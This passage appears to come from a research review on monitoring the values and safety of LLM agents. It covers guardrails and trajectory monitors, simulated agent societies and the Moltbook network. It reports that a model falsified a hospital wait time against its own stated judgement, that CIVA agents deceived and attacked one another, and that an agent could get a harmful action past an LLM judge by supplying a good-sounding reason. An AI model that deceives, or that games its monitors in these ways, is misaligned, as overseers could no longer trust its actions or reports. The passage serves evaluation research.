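One alternative is reward shaping, which deducts reward during training after an immoral action. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this method can take consequences into account, but the agent has to cause some harm to learn. Reward shaping was also less effective in their games. Even with the games' own labels, immorality was 1.26, compared with 0.13 for the penalty on Q-values.

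*SafePred* (2026) uses an LLM to describe the likely short-term and long-term effects of an action, then scores their risk before the agent acts. A detector could take those predictions as input along with the action.

Such forecasts don't reliably help. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested four models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.7-Flash, with a guardrail that blocks an action if an LLM predicts a violation. In digital office tasks, all four followed safety rules better. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed safely rose for one model and fell for the other three. The guardrail increased tokens per task about sixfold in the office tasks and threefold in the household tasks. Some safety gains remained even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from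 making the agent reconsider.

### Context that changes what an action means

Some descriptions of actions look harmless because the fact that makes the action wrong appears elsewhere. In a scenario from *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a hospital earns a bonus if its average emergency-room wait is below 30 minutes. The true average is 38, and one option is to enter 29. A detector given only "Enter twenty-nine minutes" can't detect the lie.

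Asking the agent for its own moral judgement is not a safe substitute, because an agent may act against that judgement. When OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged what the hospital worker should do, it chose the honest entry. But when it played the worker, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. In about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening, it took an action that it had judged wrong. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar gap between judgement and action, but three other models did not.

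Adding context helps only if the context is accurate. Because people judge the same act differently in different circumstances, *Morality is Contextual* (Freire and Khamassi, 2025) collected judgements from 101 people on 300 scenarios built around six core actions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that extra context made most LLMs 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose an action that breaks a moral rule. Details about good consequences had the largest effect.

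An agent that writes its own action descriptions could therefore get a harmful action past an LLM judge by adding a good reason for it. The clinic's software should use its own records for facts such as how long each patient has waited, and keep those facts separate from the agent's explanation.

### Harmless steps that add up

Reading a confidential file, writing a summary and sending an email can each be acceptable, but together they can leak private data. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor that tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The monitor uses past runs to estimate the probability of a violation within the next few steps.

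On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, with a false positive rate of 11.8%. An LLM judge given one step at a time detected 52.6%, with a false positive rate of 38.2%. Giving the judge the three most recent actions raised detection only to 57.9% and produced more false positives.

The comparison favours the monitor because the rules that define a violation use the same three measures that the monitor tracks. The type of task may also explain most of the monitor's success. Across all 357 runs, agents committed violations in every communication task and 80% of data-handling tasks, but in only 3–4% of debugging and system administration tasks. Flagging every communication and data-handling task, without checking any actions, would detect 97% of violations with a false positive rate of 12%. A moral detector that flags every post about policing uses the same shortcut.

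A fairer test would compare safe and unsafe runs of the same task. The clinic could test its agent on requests to email a summary to another doctor, some with the patient's consent and some without. The final action, "Send the summary", is the same in both cases, so the monitor would need to record whether the patient consented as well as which files the agent has read.

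## Measuring whether simulated agents hold their assigned values

An overseer can't be sure which values the clinic's agent holds. In a simulated society, researchers assign each agent's values in advance, so they can compare those values with what a detector finds. Nobody has a list of assigned values for the agents on a live platform such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The comparison also matters to social scientists who use simulated people in place of survey respondents, because their results mean little if the agents don't express their assigned values.

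### How a simulated society works

Most of these simulations have the same parts:

1. **Persona:** a prompt describes each agent, often with an age, a job and a country.
2. **Assigned values:** the prompt also states what the agent cares about. A developer could steer the agent's activations instead, but the simulations below use prompts.
3. **Interaction:** agents talk in pairs or groups. In some simulations they also work, share resources or fight.
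4. **Memory:** the software stores a summary of what happened and adds it to the agent's later prompts.
5. **Detection:** a detector, usually an LLM judge, reads the logs and labels the values behind each agent's words or actions.

Suppose Elena, a simulated shop manager, was assigned values that put personal freedom ahead of economic security. If she argues in her first conversation that shops should never automate because families need the wages, she has probably failed to show these values from the start. If she first argues that automation frees people for creative work, and argues for job security only after several conversations, her values have drifted. A detector that reads only the last conversation can't distinguish these failures, although the first suggests a problem with the prompt or the model, and the second suggests a problem with memory or the influence of other agents.

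### The World Values Survey study

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, measured both kinds of failure in a society of 1,238 agents. They based each agent on a real respondent to the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. The respondent's answers to ten questions gave the agent a high, medium or low position on two scales:

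- **Traditional to secular-rational:** from religion, family and authority to science and individual choice.
- **Survival to self-expression:** from economic and physical security to tolerance, participation and creativity.

The persona included the respondent's age, religion, education and work, along with a randomly chosen communication style. The agents held 3,895 conversations, an average of about six per agent, on 15 topics such as water limits for farmers, automation in retail and the retirement age. Each conversation paired agents from different cultural backgrounds. Before every reply, an agent estimated the other's values and decided whether to adapt to them. Afterwards, a summary of any change in its stance or values was added to its memory.

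An LLM judge, Gemini-3-Flash, placed each agent on a five-point version of each scale based on the agent's statements. One scale, for example, ran from "strongly traditional" through "balanced" to "strongly secular-rational". The judge rated each agent twice, once on its first two conversations and once on its whole history. Under the strict rule, an agent is faithful if its first rating is on the assigned side of the scale. The lenient rule also accepts "balanced". Drift is a change between the two ratings.

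| Model playing the agents | Faithful, strict | Faithful, lenient | Drift, strict | Drift, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B (2026) | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

By the strict rule, most agents failed to show their assigned values at the start, and few changed afterwards.

A persuasive communication style was the most consistent predictor of unfaithfulness. It multiplied the odds by about 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma, and by 5.0 for GPT-4o. If 40% of GPT-4o agents without a persuasive style were unfaithful, the share among otherwise similar agents with one would be 77%. Atif and colleagues suggest that an agent trying to persuade someone falls back on generic arguments the model learned in training.

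### Whether "balanced" counts as faithful

The lenient rule raises faithfulness by 3 to 8 percentage points. Most GPT-4o agents fail under the strict rule, but just under half fail under the lenient one. For the other two models, most agents fail under either rule. Sounding neutral explains few of the failures. About 95% of the Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that failed under the strict rule also failed under the lenient one.

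Both rules work poorly for agents assigned a balanced value, and 19.8% of agents were assigned one on both scales. Under the lenient rule, an agent with traditional values can pass with three of the five labels, while a balanced agent can presumably pass with only one. The strict rule treats "balanced" as a failure, and the paper doesn't explain how it scores these agents.

The simulated agents seem to have held their assigned values poorly. In the Gemini 2.5 Flash simulation, agents in the middle of the survival values scale had about 29 times the odds of being unfaithful compared with agents assigned survival values. Some of the low faithfulness may therefore come from the scoring rule.

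### How judge error could look like unfaithfulness

To choose a judge, Atif and colleagues had two people label 40 conversations. Gemini-3-Flash agreed with these people more than GPT-5.2 did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.10), so the researchers used Gemini-3-Flash. Its alpha was 0.67 with one person and 0.35 with the other, so its labels reflect one person's idea of these values more than the other's. The researchers don't report how well the two people agreed with each other.

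An unreliable judge can make faithful agents look unfaithful. Suppose every agent expresses its assigned values perfectly but passes only if the judge rates it correctly on both scales. If the judge is right 67% of the time on each scale, independently, about 45% of agents pass (0.67 × 0.67), which is close to the strict scores for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores could be corrected for such errors, as prevalence estimates are, but that would take far more than 40 labelled conversations.

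A biased but consistent judge would also report a large failure at the start followed by little drift. If it always mistakes talk about wages for a survival value, it will make that mistake in both ratings, and the agent will look stable. The study's design also favours stability. The judge gives both ratings in one response, and the first two conversations make up about a third of the average agent's history. The agents' prompt restates their values at every turn and tells them that values take time and repeated engagement to change.

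Judge error probably isn't the whole explanation, because scores rose when Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details from the prompt but kept the assigned values. Strict faithfulness was then 71% for GPT-4o, 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39% for Gemma. The judge can evidently recognise assigned values more often than the main results suggest, so details such as age and religion may well make agents less faithful to those values.

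The size of this effect is uncertain. Atif and colleagues tested only 82 agents, chosen to cover the combinations of values about evenly, and compared them with the full sample, which had a different mix. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, larger than Gemma's gain of 7. The judge's prompt also contains details about the participant, so removing them could have changed the judge's ratings as well as the agents' behaviour. Running the same 82 agents with and without the details, while hiding the details from the judge both times, would separate these explanations. Strict drift was slightly higher in this test, at 3.7% to 8.5%, but that is only three to seven agents.

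### How the population's values shifted

The errors did not cancel out across the society. The table compares the assigned values with the judge's final ratings.

| Share of agents | Assigned | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional and survival | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Balanced on both scales | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

The largest shift was among traditional agents, who moved from balanced to survival values on the second scale. This shift involved 12.8% of all agents with GPT-4o and about 21% with the other two models. Some rare combinations, such as secular-rational with survival values, also became more common. A researcher who used the Gemini 2.5 Flash society to predict support for a later retirement age would question more than three times as many traditional, security-minded agents as intended.

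The drift figures suggest that most of this distortion was present from the start, although Atif and colleagues attribute it to repeated interaction. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the traditional and survival group grew by 27 percentage points, but only 3.9% of agents drifted.

The topics may be part of the cause, because crop prices, unemployment benefits and retirement all concern economic security, which the judge's prompt includes in its definition of survival values. If the judge labels the topic rather than the values expressed, it would find survival values in almost any conversation about unemployment benefits, much as a poor moral detector flags every post about policing.

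### CIVA, a society short of resources

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when agents with different values compete to survive, whereas the World Values Survey agents only talked. Its simulation, CIVA, starts with 25 GPT-4o agents. Each begins with about eight units of resources, uses about one a day, and dies if it runs out.

Agents earn resources at three factories and share each factory's output with the others who work there. With n workers, a factory produces:

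output = capacity × 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

The three factories' capacities add up to 25. If the capacities are equal and the agents spread out evenly, total output is about 17 units a day, too little for 25 agents. Merging all three factories would raise output to 24.9. Agents can propose mergers, send messages, give resources away, create new agents or attack. A successful attack kills the victim and transfers its resources to the attacker, and a failed one has no penalty.

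Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write two prompts for each of the ten Schwartz values, one endorsing it and one rejecting it. The prompt against benevolence tells an agent to be indifferent to others' needs and focus on its own advantage. To check the prompts, they gave GPT-4o a standard values questionnaire scored from 1 to 6.

| Value | No value prompt | Endorsing prompt | Rejecting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
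| Benevolence | 5.48 | 5.93 | 1.21 |
| Security | 4.98 | 5.96 | 1.17 |

The prompts clearly changed the answers. But the model took the questionnaire outside the simulation, and questionnaire answers poorly predict how models choose in concrete situations. The prompts also shifted related values, which moved in the direction Schwartz's theory predicts only 47% of the time, about what chance would produce, although the paper calls this consistency high. An agent told to reject benevolence may therefore differ from the other agents in more than benevolence.

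The population quickly collapsed when every agent rejected benevolence or security. It stabilised when they endorsed either value, stayed low when they emphasised power, and boomed briefly when they rejected tradition. Mistral Medium, a model from another company, produced similar patterns, and the benevolence result also held in a society of 100 agents. The software counts the living agents, so these results don't depend on a judge.

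It is less clear how many agents have to reject benevolence before the society fails. The paper puts the abrupt change at about 25% of agents in one passage and about 50% in another, and three runs per level are too few to determine the threshold.

Collapse is also unsurprising in this world. The prompt instructs agents to disregard others and never act out of character, and its sample messages include an invitation to a joint attack. The world has no police or courts, and food is short from the first day. Zhang and colleagues call CIVA a stress test and limit their conclusions to scarce, unregulated settings. We can infer little from the result about how an indifferent agent would behave in a clinic with enough appointments and a supervisor.

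### Detecting deception in the logs

To explain the collapses, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 read the logs three days at a time and count seven behaviours, including cooperation, betrayal, deception and sycophancy. In one log, agent 15 invited agent 0 to join "a guaranteed attack" on agent 13, then attacked agent 0. Agent 15 had already named agent 0 as a vulnerable target in its private plan for that day. Deception was more common when more agents had the prompt endorsing power (correlation 0.87).

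The researchers checked 30 of these three-day windows by hand and found no errors. With a sample that small, up to about 10% of all windows could still contain errors. Checking labels GPT-5 has already assigned is also easier than finding behaviours it missed.

Some categories are hard to separate. The paper's example of sycophancy, "Your strength inspires me. Let's build a supportive alliance," could be flattery or ordinary encouragement. Sycophancy increased with benevolence (correlation 0.79), but part of this correlation may exist because the judge labeled warmth as flattery.

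### Guessing an agent's moral type from its actions

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, used a judge to test whether agents act on their assigned values. They simulated a hunter-gatherer society in which agents collect plants, hunt, share food energy, rob, fight and have children, who inherit their parent's moral type. Each run starts with two agents of each type:

| Type | Whom the agent cares about |
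|---|---|
| Selfish | Only itself |
| Kin-focused | Its family |
| Reciprocal | Those who care about others in return |
| Universal | Everyone, including those who have hurt it |

GPT-5-mini played the agents, and GPT-5 guessed their types from their behaviour with 89% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing among four types. Accuracy fell to 78% when the agents had no memory, and to 67% when they also had no planning or reflection steps. Memory seems to help agents act consistently with their type.

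This result is much better than the one in the World Values Survey study, but the task was easier. There are only a few types, all of them extreme, and their prompts set rules for visible behavior. Universal agents must never rob or fight, while selfish ones may steal. Only selfish agents committed robberies, so a single robbery was enough to identify an agent as selfish.

The logs may also have revealed the agents' types. In the runs used for this test, agents could see one another's types, and in another run with visible types, one agent announced that agents 7 and 8 were selfish. If the record given to GPT-5 included messages like that, it could have read the types instead of inferring them. Repeating the test with types hidden from other agents would avoid this.

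An average of 89% can also hide a serious weakness, since a judge that identified three types 95% of the time and the fourth only 71% of the time would get the same average. Zhou and colleagues report that the agents confused some types with others when the software hid the labels. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and lost potential partners. Kin-focused agents at first looked generally cooperative, because others saw them helping before noticing that they helped only relatives. An outside judge with a short record could easily make the same mistake.

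These misjudgements may have affected which agents survived. Universal agents, who help others of any type, survived in all four runs with hidden types but in only four of the eight with visible types. However, if visibility made no difference, a split this favourable to the hidden runs would still occur about one time in seven.

### A society whose agents judge one another

In Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, moral judgement is a routine part of the simulation. The society has 18 agents: two families of six and six agents without relatives. In each of 30 rounds, they form communities, discuss who should produce what, work, and share the goods. Each agent then judges the others:

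1. It rates each thing another agent did on five qualities, such as how much it helped or harmed the judging agent.
2. It writes a short moral judgement of that agent's conduct and labels it as praise, condemnation or correction.
3. It updates its trust in that agent, from 1 to 5.
4. It uses its judgements and trust levels to plan the next round.

Trust affects which agents work together. The chance of a link between two agents is 0.1 × (their average trust in each other − 1), plus a random amount between 0 and 0.3. If both agents trust each other at level 4, the chance is 45% on average. If one then condemns the other and lowers its trust in that agent to 2, the average chance falls to 35%.

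An agent that wrongly condemns another can prevent cooperation that would otherwise have happened, whereas an outside detector's false labels don't change the society. There is also no reference label to test the agents' judgements against. Each agent has its own level of strictness, so two agents can judge the same conduct differently without either malfunctioning.

The evidence that moral judgement shapes this society is mixed. Moral judgement had a statistically significant link to trust when the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but not when the full system ran on GPT-4o-mini. When Ji and colleagues removed the agents' emotional reactions, moral judgements and trust levels, the share of work proposals made to the other family fell from 6.9% to 0.7% with DeepSeek-V3, and from 10.3% to 1.3% with Gemini. Because they removed all three together, this doesn't isolate the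 effect of moral judgement. The figures for GPT-4o-mini are identical to those for DeepSeek-V3, probably because of a copying error, so they add no support.

### When similar models play the agents and grade them

In most of these studies, the judge is a close relative of at least some of the agents.

| Simulation | Models playing the agents | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma-4-E4B | Gemini-3-Flash |
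| CIVA | GPT-4o, Mistral Medium | GPT-5 |
| Hunter-gatherers | GPT-5-mini, Qwen-3.5, Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5 |

A judge model may favour text that resembles its own. The studies show no sign of a large effect. Google's Gemini-3-Flash rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Google's Gemma lowest. GPT-5 identified the moral types of Qwen and Kimi agents with 86% and 87% accuracy, close to its 89% for GPT-5-mini. But if Gemini's agents were actually less faithful to their assigned values than GPT-4o's, favouritism could still make them look equal.

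Researchers can measure favouritism by having judges from two companies grade agents from both. Suppose judge A rates 80% of company A's agents as faithful and 70% of company B's, while judge B rates 70% of company A's agents as faithful and 80% of company B's. Each judge then rates its own company's agents 10 percentage points higher. If company A's agents were better, both judges should rate them higher. Atif and colleagues tried judges from Google and OpenAI on a small sample but report full results only for Google's.

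Stereotypes shared by the agent's model and the judge are harder to detect. A model playing a traditional farmer might mention church and grandparents in every reply, and a judge trained on similar text would confidently label it traditional. A real farmer with the same values might talk only about the price of water. This risk is especially clear in CIVA, where GPT-4o wrote the value prompts and played the agents, and GPT-5 labelled their behaviour. Using a judge from another company may not help much, since Machidon and colleagues found that leading models from different companies gave similar reasons for their moral judgements.

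Stereotypes of this kind would normally make agents look more faithful than they are, so they are unlikely to explain the low scores in the World Values Survey study, where true faithfulness could be even lower. They are a bigger concern for the 89% accuracy in the hunter-gatherer society, which they could have inflated.

Counting events in the logs avoids the problem. Ji and colleagues use an outside LLM judge for only one measure, the complexity of speeches, and calculate the rest from the logs. But these counts don't show why an agent acted. An agent that gives away food may be kind or may want an ally for an attack.

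To test a judge of spoken values, researchers could ask real survey respondents to discuss the same 15 topics and mix their conversations with the agents', without telling the judge who wrote what. If the judge recovers the agents' assigned values much more often than the respondents' survey values, it is probably responding to stereotypes. If it recovers both poorly, either the judge is unreliable or a conversation about water limits reveals too little about a person's values.

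## Tracking topics and norms across networks of AI agents

Researchers who study live networks have no assigned values to check the agents against, so they can only observe what the agents write, how they vote and how both change. Most of this research concerns two networks, Moltbook and Chirper.ai.

### Moltbook and Chirper.ai

Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit that launched in late January 2026. AI agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts, while people can only watch. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that it had more than 2.8 million registered agents and 17,900 submolts.

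Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, one of the harnesses Dong and colleagues tested. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent takes part. A person installs Moltbook as a skill and verifies the agent by email and with a post on X. The agent then fetches an instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows its steps, such as checking the feed and perhaps commenting.

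Chirper.ai, which launched in April 2023, looks more like X. A person writes a short description of an agent, and the platform's model chooses what the agent posts and whom it follows. The agents ran on ChatGPT in 2023, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023). *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) covers a period when most of them ran on Claude 3.7.

### Moral content and its substitutes

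None of the main studies of these networks used a detector for moral foundations or Schwartz values. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to look for shared conventions and complaints. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled topics and toxicity. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) both combined BERTopic with emotion classifiers. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) studied Chirper.ai using BERTopic and Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier.

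| Study | Posts | Period | Closest measure to moral content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 1.04 million | 27 January – 28 February 2026 | Complaints about spam |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1.31 million | 27 January – 9 March 2026 | Toxic, manipulative and malicious content |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 122,438 | Up to 4 February 2026 | Positive or negative sentiment |
| Dube and colleagues | 361,605 | 27 January – 18 February 2026 | Emotions such as anger and disgust |
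| Hashemi and Macy | 7 million | April 2023 – May 2024 | Toxicity and political leaning |

Only the complaints come close to moral judgements, because an agent that objects to spam is criticising someone's conduct. Toxicity is a poor proxy for moral judgement, because moral criticism can be polite and an insult can lack any moral content. A topic label for ethics doesn't identify moral judgements either, because a post can discuss ethics without judging anyone. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) quotes one such post, about whether AI can be ethical.

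Counting agents with at least one flagged post can also exaggerate how common toxicity is. Hashemi and Macy found that 31% of Chirper.ai's agents had published at least one toxic post, but agents wrote about 219 posts each on average. If every agent wrote 219 posts and none of the posts were toxic, a classifier that wrongly flagged one post in 590 would still flag about 31% of agents at least once.

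Results also depend on which texts are analyzed. Li, Ma and colleagues found happiness in 79% of posts with a detectable emotion and fear in 9%. Dube and colleagues used the same kind of classifier and found fear in 43% of emotional texts, more than any other emotion. Their data included comments, which outnumbered posts about eight to one, and covered two more weeks.

### Do agents on Moltbook have norms?

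Feng and colleagues conclude that agents converge on community norms and enforce them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of enforcement and describe 92.5% of communities as covering every topic in roughly equal proportions. The two studies cover mostly overlapping periods, so timing is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

To find norms, Feng and colleagues took the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts and grouped each one's posts by their embeddings. They then used GPT-5.1-nano to check whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear convention. In 130 submolts (69%), at least one group did. A submolt where agents introduce themselves in the same format would count as having a norm even if the introductions covered every subject.

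A repeated format is also weak evidence of a norm, since a single account could produce it by posting the same text many times. Feng and colleagues checked the judge on posts that create tokens called mbc-20, which all contain the same snippet of code. The judge's descriptions separated these posts from the rest almost perfectly. This shows that the judge can recognise automated spam, but not that its other groups reflect norms.

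The evidence for enforcement also comes from mbc-20, which accounted for 57% of all posts. In submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 different posts discussing the spam, including 305 complaints such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Some complaints came from submolts that the spam had not reached. But Feng and colleagues did not test whether complaining reduced the spam, so "objection" describes the result better than "enforcement".

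Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at votes instead. They counted 3.2 million upvotes and 19,340 downvotes on posts, and only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. The ten accounts with the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Both findings can be true, because agents may object to spam in writing but almost never downvote it.

The datasets also differ. Feng and colleagues merged ten public collections, and the result peaks at more than 370,000 posts on 9 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues used their own crawler, which recorded a peak of 148,897 posts on 11–12 February. At least one dataset must be missing or duplicating many posts, so neither is a reliable record of day-to-day change.

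### How mixed the communities are

The 92.5% figure comes from Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly posts are spread over topics:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of posts on topic k. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 13 topics and counted a community as a "melting pot" if its entropy was at least 2.0. They included the 863 communities with at least ten posts.

If the entropy is in bits, as in this formula, 13 equally common topics would give 3.7. A community with 60% of its posts on one topic and the rest spread evenly over the other 12 would have an entropy of 2.4, so it would also count as a melting pot. In the typical community, the most common topic made up 23% of posts, about three times its share under an even split. The communities are clearly mixed, but "roughly equal proportions" overstates how evenly.

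Li, Ma and colleagues found much more specialised communities than Zerhoudi and colleagues did, with 73% of posts in the philosophy submolt about consciousness and identity and 66% of posts in the crypto submolt about economic activity. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that AI and technology was the most common topic in the philosophy submolt and that cryptocurrency made up only 23% of the crypto submolt.

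The categories may explain the difference for philosophy. A post asking whether an AI is conscious fits the "consciousness and identity" theme, but the other scheme could count it as AI and technology. This explanation works less well for crypto, which has an obvious category in both schemes. Li, Ma and colleagues labelled English posts by their titles. Their data also stop after about the first week, so the communities may have become more mixed later. Applying both sets of labels to the same posts, week by week, would show how much each factor contributes.

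### Whether agents influence one another

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether taking part in Moltbook changes what agents write. The average embedding of a day's posts soon became almost constant, but individual posts remained very different from one another. A stable average can therefore come from a steady mix of unrelated posts, without any agreement among the agents.

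They also tested whether agents learn from votes. For each run of ten posts by one agent, they took the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest, then checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the first group and away from the second. The results looked almost the same when they shuffled the scores at random. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's later posts more like it either.

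Feng and colleagues reached a different conclusion about votes. After an agent's most upvoted post, the average similarity between its posts and its profile description fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But they had no shuffled comparison, and a separate analysis found that this similarity also fell over an agent's first week. An agent that started posting token spam would show the same drop whether or not anyone upvoted it.

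The test with shuffled scores is the better evidence about cause, although it may miss a weak effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 54% of posts received no upvotes, which left many agents with little feedback to learn from.

Hashemi and Macy found that connected agents on Chirper.ai became about six times more similar over a year, which they interpret as social influence. Agents without a written description showed the same pattern. However, a change to the platform's model could also make all agents more alike at once. Comparing connected agents with pairs that never connected would help rule this out.

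### Human influence

People shape what agents write on both networks, which makes all these results harder to interpret. Dube and colleagues inspected OpenClaw's software and concluded that an agent's output depends mainly on its identity file, its instructions and whatever else is in its prompt at the time. Agents that seem to learn from other agents may only be responding to the posts currently in their prompts.

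Moltbook's staff can also change the behaviour of thousands of agents by editing one file. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of the instructions with activity on the platform:

- **New accounts:** after a limit on activity in the first 24 hours, an agent's average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4.
- **Idle posting:** after a redesign that told agents not to post just because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%.
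- **Choice of community:** the general submolt, the only one named in the instructions' code examples, received 63% of all posts.

A researcher who saw only the posts could mistake the second change for a new norm against idle chatter. These comparisons are also limited because several things sometimes changed at once. In late February, for example, Moltbook introduced a verification puzzle and relaxed its advice on following other agents. Daily posts then rose by 160%, and researchers can't tell from the data which change was responsible.

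An owner can also tell an agent what to write. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* traced many viral episodes on the platform to people (cited in Feng et al.) and found that four accounts produced 32% of comments (cited in Dube et al.). The complaints about spam could therefore reflect the annoyance of a few owners, and the agents' failure to adapt could be due to identity files that nobody updated.

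### Comparing topics with Jensen-Shannon divergence

Researchers often want to know whether agents discuss the same topics as people. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are inherently limited and studies the agents without comparing them to people. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) makes the comparison more controlled by having agents continue real Reddit threads.

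Their measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares two sets of topic shares, P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) ÷ 2

KL(P ‖ M) = Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ ÷ mₖ)

M is the average of the two sets, and KL measures how far each set is from that average. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no topic in common. Suppose posts are split 50:50 between agents' rights and software one month and 20:80 the next. M is then 35:65, and the two KL terms are 0.068 and 0.078, so the divergence is their average, 0.073.

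Chakraborty and colleagues took 120 threads from before ChatGPT's release and had agents running on GPT-5.2 add 15 comments to each. They fitted a BERTopic model to human comments only, then used it to assign topics to the agents' comments and to held-out human comments. When the agents had full personas, their topics diverged by an average of 0.044 from those of human comments on the same post and 0.226 from those on other posts in the same field, so the agents were responding to the particular thread and not just its general subject.

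Fitting the model to human text keeps the agents' habits from shaping the categories, but it also leaves the model with no category for subjects that only agents discuss. The model treats comments on those subjects as outliers or puts them under human topics, so agents may be discussing new subjects even when the divergence is low.

For a separate comparison with 485 Moltbook threads, Chakraborty and colleagues fitted new topics and found distinctive ones about agents' memory, coordination and identity. They measured tone and how similar the comments in a thread were to one another, rather than the divergence. Moltbook's comments were more positive, less toxic and more alike than people's. But the two sets of threads covered different subjects, which may explain some of these differences.

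### When the mix of topics changes

A shift that produces a divergence of 0.073 can greatly change a network's moral share. Suppose that in both months, 60% of posts about agents' rights and 10% of posts about software contain a moral judgement.

| | Agents' rights | Software | Moral share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that make a moral judgement | 60% | 10% | |
| Topic mix, first month | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% |
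| Topic mix, second month | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20% |

The overall share falls from 35% to 20%, even though agents moralise as often as before within each topic. A researcher who saw only the totals could wrongly conclude that the agents had become less inclined to moralise. Reporting the two rates by topic prevents this mistake.

A researcher who needs a single figure can apply the first month's topic mix to both months, which gives an adjusted share of 35% in each. This adjustment also shows real changes that the totals hide. If the moral share of posts about agents' rights rose to 70% in the second month, the overall share would still fall, to 22%, but the adjusted share would rise to 40%. A topic that appears only in the second month has no earlier rate to compare with, so it needs to be reported separately.

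Moltbook's token spam would cause an extreme version of this problem. In the data that Feng and colleagues used, 96% of posts on 9 February were mbc-20 posts, which contain code and no moral judgements. If 10% of the other posts made a moral judgement, the share across all posts that day would be 0.4%. Treating the spam as a separate topic would keep the 10% visible.

Zerhoudi and colleagues classified 27.6% of posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and their results show how much toxicity can differ between real topics.

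| Topic | Toxic | Manipulative | Malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.2% | 3.0% | 48.5% | 51.6% |
| Politics | 35.6% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 49.0% |
| Identity | 3.0% | 38.3% | 0.1% | 41.3% |
| Technology | 0.5% | 8.6% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Socialising | 0.3% | 10.9% | 0.5% | 11.6% |

If agents posted less about technical topics and more about identity, the platform's total would therefore rise even if they became no more manipulative on either topic. The breakdown also shows that harmful content is mostly scams and other abuse in posts about economics, insults in posts about politics, and manipulative rhetoric in posts about identity.

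But reporting results by topic can't correct a classifier that judges toxicity by topic. Zerhoudi and colleagues gave each text the topic and toxicity labels of the most similar groups of annotated posts, using the same embedding for both. If the annotated posts about politics were mostly hostile, a calm political post could get a hostile label because of its subject. This is a serious possibility, since the method labeled only 0.2% of political texts as safe. Annotators would need to check a sample from each topic.

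A shared topic could also explain some apparent influence between agents. Feng and colleagues found that 3.6% of comments were hostile under ordinary posts and 13.7% under hostile ones, and concluded that conflict is contagious. But a subject such as politics may attract hostile posts and hostile comments independently. Comparing hostile and ordinary posts on the same topic would separate the two explanations.

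The mix of accounts can change a total in the same way. Dube and colleagues found that the top 1% of agents produced 76% of posts and comments, so the network's moral share could fall because one busy account stopped moralising or one busy spammer arrived. Averaging the agents' individual shares gives every account equal weight, including spammers' accounts, so for each topic the researcher should report both this average and the network's overall share.
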